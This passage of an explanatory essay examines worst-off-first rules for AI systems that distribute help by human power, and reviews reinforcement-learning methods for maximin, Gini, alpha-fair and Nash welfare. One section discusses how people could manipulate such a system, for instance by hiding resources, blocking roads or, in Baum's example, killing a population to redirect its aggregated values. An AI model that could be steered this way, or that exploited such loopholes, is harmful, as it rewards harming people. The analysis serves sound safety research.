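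Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2005), in *Pairwise kidney exchange*, found similar results for patients who have willing but incompatible donors and could swap donors with another patient. A rule that makes patients' chances of a transplant as equal as possible gives nobody a reason to lie, provided that every compatible kidney is equally good. They also found that when a rule serves patients in a fixed order of priority, a patient never gains by hiding a willing donor, because each extra donor increases the number of patients she could swap with. Under a worst-off-first rule over power, by contrast, an extra resource can make its owner lose her place in the order of priority.

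Human power breaks several of the assumptions behind these proofs:

- People have more or less power, whereas a school either gets its classrooms or doesn't.
- Everyone in the proofs starts with nothing, and the rule equalises only what it hands out. A worst-off-first rule over power also compensates for what people already have, which they can hide or change.
- Participants can misreport what they need or would accept, but they can't change their real circumstances to gain a stronger claim.
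- The proofs allow lotteries, which make the set of possible outcomes convex. Lecture slides by Nisarg Shah list convexity as a condition for the more general theorem.

If a lottery decided who got the aid, Ana would no longer gain by giving up power, but she could still gain by pretending to have less. A system that applied leximin to expected power would give her a one-in-three chance of the aid, and she and Ben would both expect 4 bits. If she first dropped to 1.9 bits, both would expect only 3.45. But if she only pretended to have 1.9 bits, she would expect 4.55.

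Shared benefits cause a further difficulty. In *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005) consider groups that divide time among outcomes that affect everybody. They show that no rule can be efficient, treat all people and outcomes alike, give nobody a reason to lie, and also guarantee each of n people an outcome she likes at least 1/n of the time.

For example, suppose Ana likes films and music, Ben likes only films, and Cara likes only sport. A leximin rule divides time on a shared screen equally between films and sport, so each of them enjoys half the screen time. If Ana claims to like only music, the rule gives films, music and sport a third of the time each. She then enjoys two-thirds of the time, and Ben and Cara a third each. *Fair mixing* shows that people can't gain from such lies under the egalitarian rule if they can't use outcomes they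 claim to dislike. It's possible to keep people out of a locked room, but a street light also helps those who said it wouldn't.

Even without shared benefits, groups can sometimes manipulate a leximin lottery by lying. *Fair and Truthful Giveaway Lotteries* (2022) reports that no leximin lottery can meet the strictest standard of honesty for groups, which rules out lies that help one member without hurting the rest.

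### When someone else lowers a person's power

People may also disempower others to redirect help. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how someone could manipulate an AI system designed to follow society's combined values. They could influence whose values count, how the system measures them, or how it combines them. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a system that follows the values of everyone alive, and a rival kills that country's population so that the system will follow the rival's values. Baum focuses on values but warns that other frameworks have similar weaknesses. For instance, people could manipulate a system that promoted happiness by altering others' capacity for it.

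Someone could also exploit a system that promotes power by lowering other people's power. Suppose the indivisible aid is a clinic, and an official whose firm would build it blocks the roads to Ana's village until a typical resident's power falls from 3 bits to 1.9. The clinic then goes to her village instead of Ben's. Unlike people who lower their own power, the official bears none of the loss, so he can profit even if the residents end up worse off, and even if help is divisible.

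Someone could also disempower a stranger to draw help away from a rival. Under maximin, one victim is enough if she becomes the least powerful person and the system can increase her power at all. The Heitzig–Potham objective makes this harder. At ξ = 1, raising one victim from 0 bits to 1 reduces the total penalty as much as raising four people from 2 bits to 3. If the system could instead raise five people from 2 bits to 3, it would help them rather than the victim.

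Aggregating power has one advantage over aggregating values here. In Baum's example, the people who would have objected are dead, so a system that aggregates values registers no objection. If the victims stay on the list of people, the Heitzig–Potham objective counts their deaths as a loss of power, so a system that foresees the killing has a reason to prevent it. Under maximin, the system has that reason only if the deaths would lower the minimum level of power.

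Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to distinguish good influence from bad, because they cannot derive that standard from the combined values that people are trying to influence. Aggregating power requires such a standard too, since closing a road for repairs and closing it to attract a clinic can have the same effect on measured power. Heitzig and Potham did not study people's influence on one another's power, and they call for work that combines game theory with evidence about how people behave.

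### Possible remedies

The system could judge people by what they could attain if they tried. Individual power already does this in part, so someone who stops using a skill but still has it loses no power. If she loses the skill, and relearning it would take a year and delay all her goals by that long, her power falls by only about 0.35 bits (with γ = 0.99 per month and ζ = 2).

Designers could go further and treat a person as still having any power that she could easily have kept. But the system would then have to decide which losses were avoidable. A woman who left her job to look after her father has less power by choice, and someone with depression may look as if he isn't trying. This remedy is safest for losses that a person could quickly reverse, because a mistake then does little harm.

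The helper could also commit, for example, to basing its decision on the power people had before it announced the aid. Ana would then gain nothing by dropping to 1.9 bits, but an accident that later reduced her power would not bring her help either. Averaging each person's power over ten years is a compromise. Ana would have to stay at 1.9 bits for all ten years to bring her average below Ben's 2. But if an accident left her with 0 bits, she would have to wait four years before she had priority over him.

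Heitzig and Potham's system would probably not commit itself to refusing help. They prove that, with one perfectly rational person, its best commitment is to do what it would have done anyway, which lets her plan around it. The proof does not cover several people competing for help, and designers would have to add any deterrent themselves. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, report that Buchanan recommended an ethic of individual responsibility and institutions that avoid personal involvement in welfare programmes. A fixed rule that no official could waive would be such an institution, but it would leave a genuine victim with nobody to appeal to.

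Giving weaker priority to people with less power reduces the incentive to lower one's own power only in some cases. In both of the opening examples, help adds the same number of bits for either person, so the Heitzig–Potham objective favours whoever has less power at every positive ξ, as leximin does. The rules can differ when the aid does more for one person than for the other. Suppose it would add 1 bit to Ana's 2.1 and 3 bits to Ben's 2. Under leximin, Ana can win the aid by dropping to 1.9 bits, and she ends up with 2.9. At ξ = 1, she has to fall below about 1.19 bits to win it, which leaves her with at most 2.19. At ξ = 0.5, she would not win it even by falling to 0.

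Choosing partly at random also weakens the incentive. Under leximin, Ana could gain 1.9 bits by giving up power in the original case, where the aid is worth 3 bits to either person. If the system uses the Heitzig–Potham objective with ξ = 1 and β_r = 5, she can expect to gain at most about 0.7 bits. With β_r = 1, she can expect to gain nothing, but when she is honest and Ben needs the aid more, the system would give it to her 37% of the time.

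## Training AI systems to help the worst-off first

An aggregation rule ranks outcomes, but an AI system also has to find actions that lead to a highly ranked one. Developers often use reinforcement learning for this. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a way of choosing actions, called a policy, that earns more reward. A policy's return is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

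To apply a worst-off-first rule, researchers give the system a separate reward for each person. If r_h(t) is person h's reward at time t, her return under policy π is

J_h(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t r_h(t)]

The maximin policy maximizes the lowest of these returns. Most of the experiments below use simple rewards, such as apples collected or time spent waiting, which are much easier to measure than power.

### Why the usual methods fail

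The standard way to find the best policy is to work backwards. The best return from any state is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted best return from the state that follows. This relation, called the Bellman equation, holds for a single reward or for the sum of everyone's rewards, because the best way to continue doesn't depend on what people have already received.

Under maximin, the best choice can depend on whether the system considers each day separately or people's totals over time. Suppose Ana receives 3 units on the first day and Ben receives none, whatever the system does. On the second day, the system can either give Ana and Ben 1 unit each or give Ben 2 units. Maximin applied to the second day alone favours giving them 1 unit each. Applied to the totals, it favours giving Ben 2 units, because Ana then has 3 and Ben has 2, rather than 4 and 1.

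The system could record what everyone has received and include that record in the state. With this record, it could maximise the expected minimum, which is the ex post version of maximin. The record isn't enough for the ex ante version, which maximises the lowest expected return, because the right action after one chance event can depend on what the system would have done after another. Most of the methods below use the ex ante version.

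The best policy may also have to choose at random. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a world that has one state and three actions. At each step, the chosen action gives two people rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1). The table shows the returns when γ = 0.99.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
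| Always the first action | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the third action | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alternate between the first two | 150.8 | 149.2 | 149.2 |
| Toss a coin between the first two at every step | 150 | 150 | 150 |

With a single reward, no policy does better than the best one that always takes the same action in the same state. Here, such a policy achieves at most 100. Taking turns does almost as well as flipping the coin, but the system has to remember whose turn it is.

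### Planning with visit frequencies

*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) avoids the Bellman equation by describing a policy in terms of how often it leads to each situation. Park and colleagues start from the same idea. Let d(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the system is in state s and takes action a. The visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted transitions into it.

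Each person's return is then a simple weighted sum, Σ d(s, a) r_h(s, a), so the maximin problem becomes a linear programme:

maximise z, subject to Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) r_h(s, a) ≥ z for every person h

Computers solve such problems efficiently. The system recovers the policy by dividing d(s, a) by the sum of d over all actions in state s. In the one-state example, the solution has z = 150 and gives the first two actions a frequency of 50 each and the third 0, so the policy is the coin toss.

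Any mixture of two consistent sets of frequencies is also consistent, so the possible returns form a convex set. As in the network examples, the leximin policy is therefore max-min fair, and the system can find it in stages:

1. Solve the programme to find the highest possible minimum.
2. Find everyone whose return cannot rise above that minimum unless someone else falls below it, and fix those people's returns at that level.
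3. Maximise the lowest return among the remaining people, and repeat until everyone's return is fixed.

Suppose Cara joins the one-state example and gets 1 unit at every step whatever the system does. Her return is always 100, so (100, 100, 100) and (150, 150, 100) tie in the first stage. Fixing her return and solving again for Ana and Ben raises them both to 150. Every stage fixes at least one person's return, because if each person could gain without anyone falling below the minimum, a mixture of those changes would raise everyone above it, and the minimum would not have been the highest possible.

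The staged method is sensitive to errors. If the system slightly overestimates the first minimum, no policy can meet it at the next stage. Designers would have to allow some tolerance, which would let the system take a little from the worst-off person to benefit others, and leximin forbids this. A population of a billion could also require a billion stages.

The number of states is a more basic limit. If ten people can each be in any of 100 places, there are 10^20 possible arrangements, and the linear programme needs a frequency for every action in each one. Linear programming is therefore most useful for small worlds, where it can give an exact answer to compare with the result of training.

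### A game against an adversary

Larger problems call for a method that works with ordinary training. For any fixed weights w_h that add up to 1, maximising Σ_h w_h J_h is an ordinary problem with a single reward. Now imagine an adversary who chooses the weights to make the system's best weighted return as low as possible. The result equals the maximin value:

min_w max_π Σ_h w_h J_h(π) = max_π min_h J_h(π)

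In the one-state example, if the adversary puts a weight of 0.8 on Ana, the system always takes the first action and gets a weighted return of 240. The adversary can lower this return by moving weight to Ben, who receives nothing. At equal weights, the system's best weighted return is 150, which is the lowest the adversary can make it.

The right weights do not always determine the right policy. At equal weights, the first two actions are tied, so a system could always take the first and leave Ben with nothing. Park and colleagues solve this by adding a small bonus for choosing less predictably. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the system takes each of the first two actions 49.8% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time, which is very close to the ideal coin toss between the first two.

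The algorithm does not need a model of the world in advance. It alternates between improving the policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights. To adjust them, it tries about 20 random variations, briefly trains a copy of the system on each, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the best weighted return.

Park and colleagues compared this method with one that weighted all rewards equally, like the sum rule, and one that aimed to maximize the expected minimum reward. In a four-room maze, the system collected one item of the first type, near one exit, and three of the second type, grouped near another exit.

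| Method | First type (maximum 1) | Second type (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.96 | 2.88 |
| Equal weights | 0.76 | 2.56 |
| Expected minimum | 0.64 | 0.60 |

A perfect policy collects everything, so the two types don't conflict in the maze. The sum rule would also favour that policy, and the lower scores come from less effective training. The third method did badly because it learned only when it had collected both types, which rarely happened early on.

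A simulated road junction is a better test, because a green light for one road is a red light for another. The reward for each of the four roads fell as its cars waited longer, and the north and south roads were busier. The lowest return was −1,455 with learned weights, −1,837 with the expected minimum and −2,397 with equal weights. The algorithm learned to put 73% of the weight on the two busy roads. The roads other than the worst-off one also did far better with learned weights than with the expected minimum, so helping the worst-off road did not require neglecting the rest.

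### Following the lowest return

A simpler method uses no weights. The system runs its current policy several times, estimates each person's return, and adjusts the policy slightly to raise the lowest one. It then repeats the process. Ju and colleagues use this method, a form of policy gradient, with a neural network.

When several people are close to the bottom, each training step may help one at another's expense, so the policy can swing back and forth unless the steps get smaller. Noise also matters more than in ordinary training, because a system that picks the wrong person uses the whole step to help her. The earlier calculations show that this mistake is likely in a large population. Learned weights can spread the effort among several badly off people, as they did at the junction.

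Ju and colleagues also developed a more reliable method for small worlds that the system does not yet understand. Before each attempt, the system plans as if its rewards and the effects of its actions were the most favourable that its data make plausible, which leads it to try uncertain actions. They prove that the average shortfall from the best fair policy stays below a bound that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of attempts, so halving the bound takes about four times as many attempts.

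The tests were tiny, with two states, two actions, two people and three steps per attempt. The optimistic method came very close to the best policy after about 550 attempts. The policy gradient method did so within 1,000 updates of 20 attempts each, or 20,000 attempts in all. We can learn little from these numbers about training a system to serve a city.

Learning about power optimistically would be dangerous, because an action that turns out badly might permanently take away someone's control over her life. Ju and colleagues also offer a pessimistic version that learns only from existing records and lowers its reward estimates for actions with little data. This version suits power better, but it can find a good policy only if the records cover the situations that such a policy would lead to. If the records contain little about very disadvantaged people, the system could avoid the actions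 that would help them.

### Softer rules that are easier to train

Generalised Gini welfare sorts people's returns from lowest to highest, multiplies them by fixed weights that never increase along the list, and adds the results. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest return gives maximin. The earlier score that approximates leximin and the average over the lowest 5% of people are also special cases. The table applies generalised Gini welfare to the powers in policies A (1, 9, 9), B (2, 2, 2) and C (2, 3, 3).

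| Weights, lowest first | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6.3 | 2 | 2.7 | A, C, B |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 4.2 | 2 | 2.4 | A, C, B |
| 0.9, 0.09, 0.01 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.1 | C, B, A |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | B and C tie, then A |

This is also a game against an adversary, but the adversary can only decide who gets which of the fixed weights. It always gives the largest weight to the person with the lowest return. Designers can keep every weight above zero so that everyone's gains count, but they have to sort the returns to know which weight applies to whom.

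α-fair learning avoids sorting. During training, it divides the effect of a change on each person by that person's current return raised to the power α. If Ana's return is 10 and Ben's is 20, a small gain for Ana counts twice as much when α = 1, four times as much when α = 2, and about 1,000 times as much when α = 10.

Xu and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, their version never makes the α-fair objective worse and approaches policies that no agent could improve by changing alone. These conditions include non-negative rewards and a fully visible state. A group could still get stuck with such policies if improvement required two agents to change together.

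They tested the method with α set to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in two simulated games. In one, agents had to leave enough apples for more to grow. In the other, apples grew only if someone did the unrewarding work of cleaning a river. Higher values of α generally made the agents' rewards more equal. In the apple game, agents trained with the fair methods also collected slightly more apples than those trained to maximise the total. The gain was minimal in the river game, where an earlier method based on proportional fairness seemed to do better.

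Training became much less reliable when α was above 1. The agents with the lowest returns then dominated the objective, and if they explored badly or got stuck, training became unstable for the whole group. Smaller updates only partly solved this.

This is a reason for caution about the Heitzig–Potham objective, which corresponds to an α above 1 at every positive ξ. The comparison is imperfect because Xu and colleagues trained several agents at once, whereas Heitzig and Potham propose training a single AI system that models people as acting on predicted habits and goals. But the values of ξ that protect individuals from large populations are far higher than anything Xu and colleagues tested.

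### Fairness among self-interested agents

The methods so far assume that every agent being trained works towards the fair objective. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) instead trained agents to pursue their own rewards and added a mediator that tried to maximise the lowest return among them. The mediator influenced the agents mostly by choosing which one led each round.

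In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the followers copy the leader. If the leader cooperates, it gets 2 and each follower gets 1. If it defects, it gets 3 and each follower gets −2. Over four rounds with two players, a permanent leader who always defects gets 12 and leaves the follower with −8. If the players take turns leading, each gets 2 in total when the leaders always defect and 6 when they always cooperate. Rotating the leader is therefore not enough, because leaders also need a reason to cooperate.

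The mediator gave agents a reason to lead fairly by recording past rewards and choosing leaders partly on that basis, so that agents who led fairly could lead again. This stopped working in the last round, when there was no future leadership to win. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore let the mediator threaten to transfer rewards between agents at the end.

In five training runs per setting, the mediator reached the best possible minimum payoff in a game of chicken and came close to it in the prisoner's dilemma, with both two and four players. It did better than a fixed leader, alternating leaders or a vote. A version without the final threat came closest to the full method but did worse because agents could still defect at the end.

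A worst-off-first system can lead people to lower their own power to attract help. More encouragingly, it can also reward people for treating others well, if it controls something they want and keeps a record of how they behaved. But the followers' responses in these games were simple and known in advance, and the mediator needed the authority to transfer rewards. In society, an AI system with that authority would need oversight.

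### The case for Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for maximising the product of everyone's returns, known as Nash welfare. They prove that, apart from rescaling, it is the only measure that meets four requirements:

- It favours any policy that benefits someone and harms nobody.
- It does not matter which person gets which return.
- If one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.
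- Only the ratios between a person's returns under different policies matter, not their levels.

The first requirement is the strong Pareto principle, which maximin fails. Both maximin and generalised Gini welfare fail the last requirement, because multiplying one person's rewards by a constant can change how they rank policies. Suppose one policy gives Ana and Ben returns of (2, 6) and another gives them (3, 5). Maximin ranks the second policy higher. If Ana's rewards were ten times as large, the returns would be (20, 6) and (30, 5), and maximin would rank the first higher, although the ratio between each person's returns under the two policies is unchanged. Nash welfare ranks the second higher in both cases.

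The ratio requirement is reasonable if different people's rewards can't be compared. But a worst-off-first rule depends on comparing them, so anyone who thinks it matters who has less will reject the requirement. The theorem shows what follows if reward levels aren't compared, but it doesn't justify leaving out the comparison.

How Nash welfare ranks distributions of power depends on the unit of the returns. If returns represent attainable goals, Nash welfare, like proportional fairness, gives the same ranking as the sum rule over individual power. If they represent bits, one person with 0 bits makes the product zero, and the floor effect reappears.

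Mandal and Gan also prove that the best Nash policy gives each person at least 1/n of what she would get under the maximin policy, where n is the number of people. This guarantee is useful for a family of four, but for a country 1/n is so small that the guarantee is almost worthless.

They find that Nash welfare is much harder to learn than maximin. For Nash welfare, the guaranteed limit on welfare lost during learning grows exponentially with the number of people, while the limit for maximin does not depend on the number of people. Part of the difference in scale arises because Nash welfare multiplies people's returns together, which produces enormous numbers when there are many people. Ju and colleagues instead use the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which favours the same policy. Their limit does not grow exponentially, but it requires everyone's return to stay above some positive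 level.

### From reward to power

In all these experiments, the system receives a reward that a program can count. No such count exists for a person's power, so the system has to infer it from predictions.

Heitzig and Potham's measure requires a model of how each person would act in pursuit of each possible goal. In their 2025 version, the modelled person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise tends to choose actions that seem likely to achieve the goal. She also assumes the AI system will do the worst thing its commitments allow. For example, she might be able to give a robot her key so that it could let her in later. If the robot has made no promise, the model predicts that she will keep the key. If it has committed to opening the door when asked, she can rely on it and can achieve more goals. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to encourage AI systems to make commitments, not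 because they thought people were that pessimistic.

A system serving a million people with 1,000 possible goals each would need a billion attainment probabilities for every state, compared with a million returns in the methods above. Heitzig and Potham hope to reduce that number by sampling goals, but a small sample is least reliable for the people who matter most to a worst-off-first rule. If someone can attain 500 of 1,000 goals, a random sample of 100 usually gives her power to within about 0.1 or 0.2 bits. If she can attain only ten, the sample has more than a one-in-three chance of missing all of them, which would make both her estimated power and the combined score for everyone minus infinity.

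People's power also depends on what the AI system will do. For example, a locked door does not limit someone if the system would open it for them. Changing the system's policy therefore changes the quantity it is trained to increase. If people's behaviour depended on the policy too, training might never settle, or might settle on any of several outcomes.

Heitzig and Potham deal with this in two phases. The system first predicts people's behaviour from their habits, goals and cautious expectations, without using its own policy. It then holds those predictions fixed while it works out its policy and people's chances of attaining their goals. In a small world that never returns to an earlier state, it can calculate these exactly by working backwards from the end. In larger worlds, it has to learn approximations. Holding the predictions fixed makes the method stable, but the system may not foresee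 how people adapt to its policy, for example by neglecting their skills.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's powers at each moment, so the system can treat the score as an ordinary reward and, unlike in the methods above, use the Bellman equation. Designers could do the same with the lowest individual power at each moment. But combining powers at each moment, rather than comparing long-term returns, can change which policy is best. If the payments in the one-state example were bits of power, both the momentary minimum and the Heitzig–Potham objective with ξ = 1 would favour always giving Ana and Ben 1 bit each. Maximin over long-term returns would favour the coin toss, which gives each of them 1.5 bits on average but leaves one of them with none at every moment.

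For power, the steadier policy may well be better, because someone with no options today could suffer a harm that later options cannot undo. Neither Heitzig and Potham's one-person gridworld test nor the bystander experiments covered such choices. A more informative test would put several people, including one the system can barely help, in a world small enough for exact calculation, and check whether training finds the policy that each rule ranks first.
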